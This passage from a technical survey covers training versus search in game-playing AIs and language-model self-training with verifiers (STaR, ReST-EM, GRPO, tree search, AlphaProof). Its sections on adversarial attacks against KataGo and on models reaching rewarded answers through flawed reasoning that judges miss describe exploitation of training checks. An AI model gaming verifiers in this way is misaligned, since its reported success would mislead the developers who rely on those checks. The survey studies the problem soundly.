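Miłosz and colleagues also found that puzzles can be a misleading measure of playing strength. Training the network on puzzles alone raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8%, closer to that of search, but made it about 258 Elo weaker in games.

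### Trading training for search

More training or more search at each move can make a game-playing program stronger. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can substitute for the other in Hex. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models of various sizes and saved copies at different stages of training. He then tested some of these copies on a 9×9 board, using search trees of 1 to 512 positions instead of the 64 used in training.

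Ten times as much training computation reduced the search computation needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen. This held down to a search tree with a single position, which amounts to playing without look-ahead. If the network stays the same size, a program that needs to search 225 positions per move would need 15 after ten times as much training, and one after a hundred times as much.

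Whether the extra training is worthwhile depends on how much people will use the program. If training takes compute $T$ and searching takes $s$ per move, ten times the training takes an extra $9T$ and saves $14s/15$ on every move. The savings exceed the extra training compute after about $9.6\,T/s$ moves. For a single hard position, searching is the better choice.

Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training for the same improvement, and was surprised that the two traded off almost evenly. He explains that a search only has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to improve the network across all the positions that might come up.

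It is unclear how far the exchange rate between training and search extends. On a 9×9 board, Jones's best players were on par with perfect play, so neither more training nor more search could improve them. Chess and Go programs are not close to that limit. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also grows predictably with training computation in Connect Four and Pentago, but this doesn't establish that training can replace search at the same rate in those games.

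### Why some of the search should remain

A forward pass performs the same number of steps in every position, while a search can continue for as long as the position requires. The Leela transformer's 15 layers must run in order because each layer uses the output of the one before.

Ladders in Go show the difference. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to escape, and the chase zigzags across the board. Whether the capture works can depend on a single stone at the far end. The further the ladder runs, the more steps it takes to read move by move. People learn ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. KataGo, a later Go program, uses ordinary code to mark the stones that a ladder can capture and includes those marks as part of the network's input.

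The argument has limits because a layer need not correspond to a move, and a network might learn a shortcut, such as checking the diagonal for a stone that would stop the ladder. Games also have to end (after at most 722 moves in AlphaGo Zero), so no position requires endless calculation. We should expect some positions to need more sequential steps than a given network has, but we can't tell from this argument how many positions do.

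The chess results fit this expectation. Miłosz and colleagues tested the Leela transformer on puzzles with a forced checkmate in one to five moves, counting a puzzle as solved only if every move kept the mate:

| Moves to mate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 99.9% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 77.2% | 58.0% |
| Estimated accuracy on the first move | 99.9% | 98.9% | 93.7% | 83.3% | 75.2% |

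Longer puzzles offer more chances to go wrong, so the top row exaggerates the effect of depth. The bottom row roughly corrects for this. A correct first move in a mate in five leaves a mate in four, so dividing the mate-in-five accuracy (58.0%) by the mate-in-four accuracy (77.2%) estimates how often the first move was right. This assumes the remaining position is about as hard as an ordinary mate in four. Even with the correction, accuracy falls steadily with depth.

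But a shortage of steps can't explain all the failures. When Miłosz and his co-authors trained the network further through self-play without search, its accuracy on mates in four rose from 77% to 81% with the same number of layers. Before this training, the network ranked the correct move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. In many of these positions, it had evidently computed something useful but ranked the correct move slightly too low, much as with the lost solutions that Sandmann and colleagues found.

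Adding layers doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Ruoss and colleagues compared transformers with the same total number of weights and found that those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of puzzles, respectively. But the deeper networks had narrower layers, so depth might still help in a larger network.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Ratings and puzzle scores average over positions that come up in normal play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, instead looked for positions where a strong program fails badly. They chose KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which trains on its own search much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained an opponent with AlphaZero's method, except that the opponent always played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

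The first opponent that Wang and his co-authors trained beat KataGo's network 99.9% of the time by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. They then blocked this with a fixed rule about when KataGo could pass and trained a second opponent, which won all 1,048 games against the network without search. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and leave it undefended until it was lost.

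Search gave KataGo only limited protection against the attacker. The attacker still won 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. It won 72% when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move without the passing rule. The search uses the same network to evaluate positions, so it presumably repeats the network's misjudgement unless it looks far enough ahead to reach the capture.

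The attacker was a poor Go player in general and lost to amateurs, yet it could beat KataGo, which could beat professionals. Elo ratings cannot describe this cycle because they assume transitivity. A network could close nearly all of the rating gap to its search and still have a weakness like this one.

Self-play probably left the weakness in place because it seldom produced ring-shaped groups and both players misjudged them in the same way. KataGo's developer later added positions from the attacks to its training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 simulations. The May 2024 version had another round of defensive training, but a new attacker won 56% of games against it with a larger, oblong ring, even at 65,536 simulations. The lower win rates suggest that the extra training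 made attacks harder. However, it did not teach the network to judge ring-shaped groups in general, although people find all of these shapes easy to handle.

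## Training language models on their own checked answers

A language model can search for an answer by trying many times. The developer samples several answers to each problem, trains the model on those that a verifier accepts, and repeats the process with the improved model. This is expert iteration with a much cruder search than MCTS. The model doesn't use one attempt to guide the next, and the verifier selects only among finished answers.

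For a mathematics problem, the verifier usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a known one, allowing for differences in notation or rounding. For a program, it runs tests. The early work relied on fixed rules, but *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, also describes language models that judge answers. The training text includes the chain of thought as well as the answer, so the model mostly learns to reason better rather than memorizing answers.

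### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied this loop to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They had thousands of questions with known answers but only about ten worked solutions per task. Each round had four steps:

1. The model sees the worked solutions and then writes reasoning and an answer for each training question. It always picks the most probable next token, so it makes one attempt per question.
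2. The developer keeps the attempts that end in the right answer.
3. For the other questions, the model sees the right answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. The developer keeps this reasoning if it does reach the answer.
4. The developer trains the original GPT-J on everything kept and uses the result in the next round.

Zelikman and his co-authors call the third step rationalisation. Without it, questions that the model always gets wrong add nothing to the training data, and progress stops once the model solves no new questions. They delete the hint before training, so the model learns from the solution as if it had been found without help.

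In one task, GPT-J added two numbers by writing out the sum digit by digit. It initially got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. One round with rationalisation raised this to 32%, and after 16 rounds the model solved 89.5% of sums with one to five digits. A GPT-J trained on 10,000 sums without any working reached 76.3%. Rationalisation also let the model improve on sums of several lengths at once, whereas without it the model generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

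The team also used CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options, and GSM8K, a set of word problems for schoolchildren:

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J with worked solutions in the prompt | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J trained on final answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5% | 10.7% |

The best CommonsenseQA result nearly matched GPT-3's 73.0%, although GPT-3 was 30 times larger and had been trained on final answers. On GSM8K, rationalisation supplied solutions to only another 0.5% of the training questions, so it could make little difference. The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds. It failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on the addition problems.

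### ReST-EM

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used larger models from Google's PaLM 2 family and took many random samples per problem instead of one. They call their method ReST-EM because it is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a technique for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden. Here the solution is hidden, because the training set specifies only which answers count as right.

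Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if the verifier accepts solution $y$ to problem $x$, and 0 otherwise. The model's chance of success is

$$P_\theta(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can add this up over every possible text. EM instead alternates between two steps. The E-step takes the current model's distribution over solutions and removes the wrong ones:

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)\, p_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)}{P_{\theta_t}(x)}$$

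The M-step trains the model to imitate what remains:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\max_\theta \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This works because, for any $q$ that covers only right solutions,

$$\log P_\theta(x) \;\geq\; \sum_y q(y \mid x) \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}$$

The E-step makes the two sides equal for the current weights, and the M-step then raises the right-hand side, so the left-hand side can't fall when averaged over the training problems. This guarantee is weaker in practice because the developer has a limited number of samples and stops training early. It also doesn't cover new problems.

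Suppose the model gives 6% of its probability on one problem to a sound solution, 2% to a solution in which two mistakes cancel out, and 92% to wrong answers. The E-step changes these to 75%, 25% and 0%. Both solutions that reach the right answer become 12.5 times more likely, so the flawed one is still a third as likely as the sound one. Unlike MCTS, which ranks moves, this search doesn't rank the solutions that reach the right answer.

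In each round, Singh and his co-authors sampled 32 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory problems in APPS, a coding set. On the MATH test set, accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 points for the largest. The gains on APPS were 5.6 and 6.4 points.

Singh and colleagues also found that a copy of the model trained on the model's own solutions did better than a copy trained on human-written ones. Both copies were trained on the same 5,000 or so MATH questions, with one solution to each. Singh and colleagues suggest that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write anyway.

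Each round of the loop raised accuracy on the training problems. On new problems, however, most of the improvement on MATH came from the first round, and on APPS the second round made the model worse. The smaller APPS training set probably made overfitting more likely.

### Accepted answers as a policy gradient

Training on accepted answers is closely related to REINFORCE, the method that the Hex researchers compared with expert iteration. The slope of the success probability with respect to the weights is

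$$\nabla_\theta P_\theta(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

because $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$. The term $\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the ordinary training step that makes the text $y$ more probable. An accepted answer contributes one such step, and a rejected answer contributes nothing. Filtering and then training is therefore a policy-gradient step with a reward of 1 or 0.

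The match is exact only for the first step after sampling. STaR and ReST-EM take many steps on the same solutions, which gradually become less like what the current model would write. STaR also departs from the formula by using the most probable answer instead of a random sample.

### RLVR and the group-relative update

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has largely replaced both methods. It keeps the verifier but updates the model continually on new samples. The best-known version uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. That paper scored answers with a learned reward model, and later systems replaced the reward model with a verifier.

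GRPO samples a group of $G$ answers to the same question and scores each by how much better it did than the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token of answer $i$ gets this number, the advantage. Earlier methods estimated the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model itself, and GRPO saves that cost by using the group's average. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a group of 64, the advantages are:

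| Right answers in the group | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +7.94 | −0.13 |
| 4 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 60 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 64 | 0 | none to score |

A group with only right or only wrong answers gives the model no training signal. A rare success or rare failure produces a large update. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the large updates come from dividing by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Some versions omit this division.

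For each token $t$ of answer $i$, GRPO then computes

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}$$

and training maximises the average of this quantity, taken first over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers in the group. Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current weights divided by its probability at the time of sampling. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a token in a good answer earns nothing more once it has become 20% more likely. This matters only when the developer makes several updates on the same samples. The last term penalises the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the one that training started from. If $s$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the current model's, then

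$$D_{i,t} = s - \log s - 1$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise.

Unlike filtering, reinforcement learning also uses wrong answers, by training the model to make them less likely. A verifier's mistakes also do more harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that rule-based checkers in mathematics reject many valid answers because of how the model wrote them. A filter discards such an answer, but GRPO trains the model to avoid it.

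The second change is to keep sampling answers from the current model during training. *DeepSeekMath* compared this with sampling once from the starting model, using a 1.3-billion-weight model and filtering the answers for correctness in both cases. The two methods did about equally well early in training, when the current model was still similar to the starting one, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later. GRPO did better still, but its reward came from the learned model while the filters only checked the answer, so the extra gain may not be due to negative examples alone.

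The penalty limits drift, as STaR and ReST-EM did by returning to the original model each round. Not everyone considers the penalty necessary, and some GRPO runs set $\beta$ to zero.

The best-known demonstration is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO directly from a pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that the model had no worked solutions to imitate and that its rewards came only from rules that checked the answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning grew longer and it began to recheck its steps, although nobody had programmed either behaviour. Because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, DeepSeek alternated imitation and reinforcement learning for the final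 model, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Developers have kept adjusting GRPO. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, credits one variant, Dr. GRPO, with removing a bias towards long answers. Averaging over the tokens of each answer can cause such a bias, because it penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less than each token of a short one. Another variant, GSPO, computes the probability ratio for the whole answer instead of for each token.

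### What the model never samples

The main constraint on all these methods is that training can't directly reinforce an answer that the model never produces. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a model solves a problem on 1% of its attempts, 64 attempts will include at least one success about 47% of the time. At a success rate of 0.1%, that falls to about 6%, and a 95% chance of at least one success would take about 3,000 attempts. Plain sampling lacks the exploration bonus of MCTS, which is one reason to use tree search with language models too.

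A model may need to see more than one success. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many it needs in a puzzle world where they controlled everything the model had seen before. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest four times out of five. Occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games and varied how often those games showed switching tools at that point, from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They then applied GRPO without the drift penalty or division by the standard deviation.

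The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched tools and won, which the researchers could compute from the model before training. Across 400 runs, about 10 such groups gave a run a one-in-ten chance of learning to switch, about 35 gave even odds, and about 80 gave a nine-in-ten chance. Below the threshold, the model kept earning rewards with the key, and training cut its already small probability of using the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

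Models could often still learn a rare action with more training. When the switch appeared in at most 1 of every 232 decisions in the games, none of 90 runs learned it. But at 1 in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned it when given four or eight times as many attempts, close to the 15.1 predicted from the count.

The constraint also applies less strictly to a single problem than to a skill. Most runs learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned from the other rules to change tools after repeated failures. Similarly, in STaR, learning to solve shorter sums helped the model solve longer ones.

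The figure of 35 is specific to this world and this training recipe. Changes such as a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it, although the count remained the best predictor in all twelve variations tested. The largest model in the experiment had 85 million weights. The researchers also looked at a model with 7 billion, but it couldn't play whole games reliably enough for them to repeat the experiment. There is a separate dispute over whether RLVR gives large language models new abilities or makes their existing abilities more dependable.

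### Choosing samples, problems and starting points

Sampling more attempts per problem finds rarer solutions, but the extra successes in a group add less and less. If an attempt succeeds 1% of the time, getting 35 groups with at least one success takes about 9,700 attempts in groups of 256, but about 3,600 in groups of 4. Smaller groups also did better in the puzzle experiments. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. Repeating problems also helped, since each repetition gives the model another chance to succeed.

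Sampling more randomly can hurt a weak model. Zelikman and colleagues tried it as an alternative to rationalisation and consistently got worse results, because it produced more correct answers reached through bad reasoning. In the addition task, the written working eventually became meaningless. Singh and his co-authors also sampled randomly but got good results, probably because their models were much stronger to begin with.

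Models seem to learn the most from problems of intermediate difficulty. In ReST-EM, the biggest gains came on questions that the original model got right between 25% and 75% of the time. GRPO's formula similarly gives a group of answers the most total weight when half of them are right.

Easy problems can also supply far more of the training data than hard ones. Exact EM weights every problem equally, but with 32 samples per problem, one that the model solves 90% of the time yields about 29 accepted solutions, and one that it solves 5% of the time yields one or two. Singh and his co-authors therefore kept at most ten solutions per problem. Keeping several seemed to help. On the same 5,000 or so questions, the full method beat a version that used one solution per question, though it also ran for more rounds.

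Results on restarting from the original model appear to conflict. When Singh and colleagues retrained the original model in each round, it did as well on APPS as a model trained continuously and considerably better on HumanEval, a different coding test. In the puzzle world, restarting hurt. Nine of ten runs succeeded with an undivided budget, but only three of ten did when the same total was split among eight fresh starts.

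ReST-EM and the puzzle runs differ in what they keep when the weights are restarted. ReST-EM carries over the solutions that the latest model found, which contain the progress made so far. The puzzle runs discarded everything, so they lost the gradual rise in the probability of success. Restarting the weights can protect a model's other abilities, provided that the developer keeps the discoveries.

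### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The most serious problem with this procedure is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and training then reinforces both. In CommonsenseQA, random guessing gets 20% of the questions right. If a model solves 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest, it gets 52% right, and nearly a quarter of its accepted answers are lucky guesses. Rationalisation makes this worse, because a model that is given the answer can write almost any reasoning before it. Singh and colleagues dropped the technique after preliminary experiments in which it produced many more solutions with bad reasoning and correct answers.

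Checking each step is the most direct way to detect the problem. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a 32-billion-weight language model to look for invalid steps in solutions with correct final answers. It found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of these solutions, depending on which of three models wrote them. When one model was trained with GRPO, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct solutions that contained flaws stayed near 30%. Rewarding only final answers gives no reason for that share to fall, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether the solution is sound or flawed.

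These rates depend on the judge. Ding and his co-authors found that many models were too strict as judges and objected to trivial faults such as an unsimplified fraction. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) has a model check each chain of thought three times. If a judge misses a flaw 20% of the time, requiring three passes would cut this to 0.8%, but only if its mistakes are independent. A judge that can't recognize a certain kind of flaw will miss it in all three checks, and a model in training can learn to exploit this.

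Human readers may not be much better judges. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations by how well they justified an answer, and the workers were 74% more likely to prefer STaR's explanations to human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign that good explanations are hard to get from people. But ranking explanations by how convincing they seem doesn't establish that their steps are valid.

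Flawed solutions can be of some use in training. Ding and co-authors gave sound solutions a reward of 1, flawed ones 0 and wrong answers −1. While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the group's average reward is below zero, so a flawed solution gets a positive advantage. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, its advantage becomes negative. This scheme reduced the share of flawed solutions and improved results on AIME and GPQA. An earlier trial that penalised flawed solutions from the start also ended up ahead of ordinary training, but improved more slowly at first.

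For code, additional tests serve a similar purpose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 cases in which a program earned its reward but failed more thorough tests. The program was wrong in about 48% of these cases (uncertainty range 36% to 61%), and the rest had other explanations, such as a faulty test or a timeout. Because the 48% is a share of these suspicious cases and not of all rewarded programs, it isn't comparable with the rates for mathematics. The audit attributes the undeserved rewards to selection rather than to the model learning to exploit the tests.

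A third check is to vary the problem so that a lucky shortcut no longer works. Zelikman and colleagues trained a model on shorter sums, then tested it on numbers with nine and ten digits. It solved many of these, which would be unlikely if its written working were nonsense. Singh and colleagues tested models on a recent Hungarian school exam and graded the solutions by hand. Several models that did well on GSM8K did badly on this exam, while the ReST-EM model did well on both. Such tests can expose a bad method, but they don't measure how many training solutions used one.

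Formal proof is the strictest check because a proof checker examines every step, so an invalid argument for the stated theorem earns no reward. But somebody has to translate the original problem into formal language, and a mistake in the translation can lead the model to produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

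## Using tree search and proof search to teach language models

Sampling complete answers is a wasteful way to search, because a single mistake near the end of a long solution makes the verifier reject the whole attempt, and the next one starts from scratch. A tree search could keep the good opening and try other endings. But AlphaZero's tree search relies on a short list of legal moves, a usable estimate of who is winning, and visit counts that belong to distinct moves, none of which text provides by itself.

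### What counts as a move

A Go player has at most 362 options on any turn, counting a pass. A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, so two tokens already allow about ten billion continuations. The model gives nearly all of them negligible probability, but many of the rest differ only in wording. A search that branched at every token would therefore use much of its compute on choices that don't change the meaning, such as "so" or "therefore".

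Most systems therefore treat a longer piece of text as one move. Shorter moves let the search change course more often, but they make the tree larger. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts these systems by what each node of the tree contains. In some, a node contains the whole solution so far, which gives the evaluator the full context. In others, it contains only the current state and one step, which is simpler to judge. In a third group, every node is a complete solution and a move rewrites it.

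*DeepSearch* (2025) builds a tree during reinforcement learning and starts a new node every 256 tokens, so a solution within its 16,384-token budget can span at most 64 nodes. In tests of node lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens, long nodes made the tree narrower and less likely to contain a correct solution.

Search is easier with text in one respect, because there is no opponent. An earlier survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes MCTS for language models as a single-player search. A program looking for a proof can stop at the first one that works, while a chess program must account for the strongest reply.

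### How to value half a solution

A verifier can check a finished answer, but the search also has to choose which unfinished answers to continue. One option is to complete them and pass the results back up the tree, as the Hex program did with random play. Another is to train a process reward model, which scores partial solutions directly. Some systems have the language model judge its own work, or count an answer as good if most other attempts reach the same one.

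According to Wei and colleagues, tree search works best where answers can be checked reliably, as in mathematics and programming, and reported gains there are routinely 10–40% over taking the model's most probable answer. Those gains come while the search is running, and training them into the model is harder.

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried to train a language model on answers found by tree search, but gave up. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team divided answers into smaller parts and used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), guided by a pretrained value model, to find answers to a set of questions. They then trained both the language model and the value model on the results and repeated the process. The search could improve answers at inference time, but further rounds of training didn't keep improving the model.

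The team blamed the size of the search space and the difficulty of training a value model to judge each small step. They limited how far the search could extend each node to keep the tree manageable, but *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that this could leave the model stuck in a local optimum.

### Paraphrases and visit counts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing*. Standard MCTS gives a bonus to branches with few visits. Unlike different moves in Go, two branches of text may express the same idea in different words, yet MCTS counts their visits separately.

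In one example, three branches continue the same algebra problem. Branch A makes a substitution and has eight visits. Branch B makes the same substitution in different words and has one visit. Branch C uses a different method and also has one visit. The bonus is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits, so B and C both get about 2.8 times A's bonus, even though the search has already explored B's substitution through A.

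Zhang and his co-authors calculate the cost for a simplified problem in which a program chooses repeatedly between actions with uncertain rewards. Suppose that every inferior approach comes in $m$ equivalent versions and the best approach in only one. If $\Delta_c$ is how much worse approach $c$ is than the best, the total reward lost after $T$ choices is approximately

$$2\log T\sum_c \frac{m}{\Delta_c} \quad\text{with separate counts, and}\quad 2\log T\sum_c \frac{1}{\Delta_c} \quad\text{with shared ones.}$$

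If every bad idea has five wordings, the program eventually loses five times as much as it would with one wording per idea. Paraphrases would also distort AlphaZero's training target. A strategy with 60% of the visits, spread evenly over five wordings, would appear as five moves with 12% each and rank below a single-wording strategy with 40%.

Sharing counts between paraphrases requires a way to recognise them. Each time a piece of text comes up, Zhang and colleagues' program flips a set of coins, scores each flip as +1 or −1, and trains a small add-on to predict the scores from the model's activations. After one visit, the add-on can learn the scores exactly, so its predictions have a mean square of 1. After four visits, the best prediction for each coin is the average of its four scores, and the mean square falls to about 1/4. After $n$ visits it is about $1/n$, so its inverse estimates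 the number of visits. Similar activations lead to similar predictions, so visits to one wording also count towards another.

The researchers trained two models and tested them on five mathematics competitions. The comparison includes DAPO, a relative of GRPO that uses no tree. The scores are average accuracies in percent:

| Training | When answering | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | No search | 10.00 | 30.46 |
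| DAPO | No search | 21.63 | 51.96 |
| Ordinary MCTS | No search | 22.33 | 53.29 |
| MCTS with learned counts | No search | 24.25 | 54.00 |
| MCTS with learned counts | Search with learned counts | 32.79 | 66.50 |

The rows without search show how much the weights themselves improved. Ordinary MCTS beat DAPO by only 0.7 and 1.3 points, which is consistent with DeepSeek's disappointing results. Learned counts raised that advantage to 2.6 and 2.0 points, and turning the search back on added another 8.5 and 12.5 points.

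By the measure used for chess networks, training with learned counts closed 63% and 65% of the gap between the starting model and the full search. But DAPO closed 51% and 60% of it without building a tree, so most of that progress came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Two other variants of DAPO, which reward uncertain or unfamiliar reasoning, came within 0.8 points of the learned-count models when none of the models used search.

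The repair is also partial. Sixteen updates on one branch raised the learned count of branches with the same reasoning by only 5.5%, while the count of branches with different reasoning fell by 3.2%. The add-on no longer learns when the model answers test questions, so its counts reflect what was familiar in training and don't rise as the current search revisits a branch. The benefit at that stage presumably comes from steering the search towards reasoning that training had neglected, since it can't come from keeping better track of the current tree.

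### AlphaProof

The clearest success with tree search avoids most of these problems by not using ordinary language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with a small core program that checks every step.

A move in AlphaProof is a tactic, a short command that changes what remains to be proved. For example, a tactic might introduce $p$ as the smallest prime factor of $n!+1$. Lean executes the tactic and returns the new list of assumptions and goals. The search discards invalid tactics. If two tactics lead to the same state, apart from the names and order of the assumptions, the search merges them and keeps the one that uses fewer resources. Lean can therefore identify many paraphrases exactly, without estimating how similar they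 are.

The number of possible tactics is unlimited, so a network with 3 billion weights samples a few at each state. The search asks for more if it keeps returning to that state. The same network estimates how many tactics the proof still needs. If that estimate is $T$, the search uses

$$Q = \gamma^{\,T-1}$$

as the value of the move, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor, so that nearly finished proofs score close to 1.

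A tactic can also split a goal into several parts that all need proofs. If one part seems to need three tactics and another nine, AlphaProof values the state at nine and tends to work on the nine-tactic part first, because the split is useless if that part fails. AlphaProof keeps one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of simulations, without committing to a move along the way as a chess program must.

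#### Training on found proofs

AlphaProof needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a Gemini model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements, many of them alternative translations of the same problem. Its developers trained the network first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then on some 300,000 steps from human proofs.

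Before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the translator correctly translated 60% of a sample of 50 IMO problems on the first attempt. Its mistakes hardly mattered for training. A translation that omits a condition may turn a true theorem into a false statement, but AlphaProof can practise by disproving it. The system chose at random whether to try to prove or disprove each statement.

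It then repeated the AlphaZero loop with some changes:

1. A scheduler picks a statement, preferring new ones and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. Repeated failure earns a statement a longer search, up to a limit.
2. The current network guides the search for a proof or a disproof.
3. Lean checks the result.
4. The network trains on the steps of successful proofs and disproofs, with 10% of each batch still coming from human proofs. Failed attempts add nothing.

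AlphaGo Zero's network learns from how the search divided its visits among moves. AlphaProof's network learns only which tactic was used at each step of a finished proof and how many steps remained. These examples record less about each search, but each is guaranteed to be part of a valid argument, unlike steps from solutions written in ordinary prose.

This loop took about 80,000 TPU days (a TPU is Google's AI chip), and the translations took another 100,000. By the end, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations per problem, a level earlier versions could not reach even with vastly more search. This is good evidence that the weights had absorbed results of the search, though they still guided a search rather than replacing it.

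#### Training on variants of one problem

For the hardest problems, the team repeated the training at test time. A Gemini model wrote variants of the target problem, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps. Promising variants became the basis for more, until there were hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof's network then trained on the variants and the target together, with the same reinforcement-learning loop, until it proved the target.

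The solve rates, with geometry excluded from the IMO set, were:

| Method and computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates. The table doesn't prove that training on variants beats a longer search, because the last row used a thousand times as much computation as the 12-hour search. Between two minutes and 12 hours of search, scores on both sets rose about 4 points for every tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, search alone would have gained another 12 or 13 points, compared with the 15 and 17 gained from training on variants. But searches often stop improving, and Hubert and colleagues report that the variants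 led to proofs of problems that extensive search had failed to solve.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It spent two to three days on this training for each. Experts had translated the problems by hand. When a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, another Gemini model suggested 500 candidates, and AlphaProof eliminated many of the wrong ones by disproving them. A separate system solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. AlphaProof was also weakest at combinatorics on past IMO problems, solving 20% of them compared with more than 70% in algebra and number theory.

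The copy that learns from the variants starts with the general network's weights and specializes in one problem, or in several if the developer trains on them together. Hubert and colleagues describe no step that returns what it learned to the general network, and they don't say whether they kept the specialists. The method doesn't require either step, because its output is a proof. Each new problem starts from the general network, which has learned from past searches.

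### rStar-Math and other searches in ordinary prose

rStar-Math applies a similar loop to mathematics without a proof checker. Wei and colleagues include it among the systems that store the solution so far at each node, use a reward model to judge it, and typically run 16 to 128 simulations to a depth of 8 to 20 steps. They also cite it as a foundational example of repeated self-training on solutions found by MCTS.

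Loops of this kind can store their discoveries in the language model, by training it on good solutions so that it learns to write such steps itself, or in a reward model, by training it to recognise promising steps. AlphaProof uses a single network for both. In either case, the tree is discarded after training, and only the effect of its successful paths remains in the weights.

### Writing the search out as text

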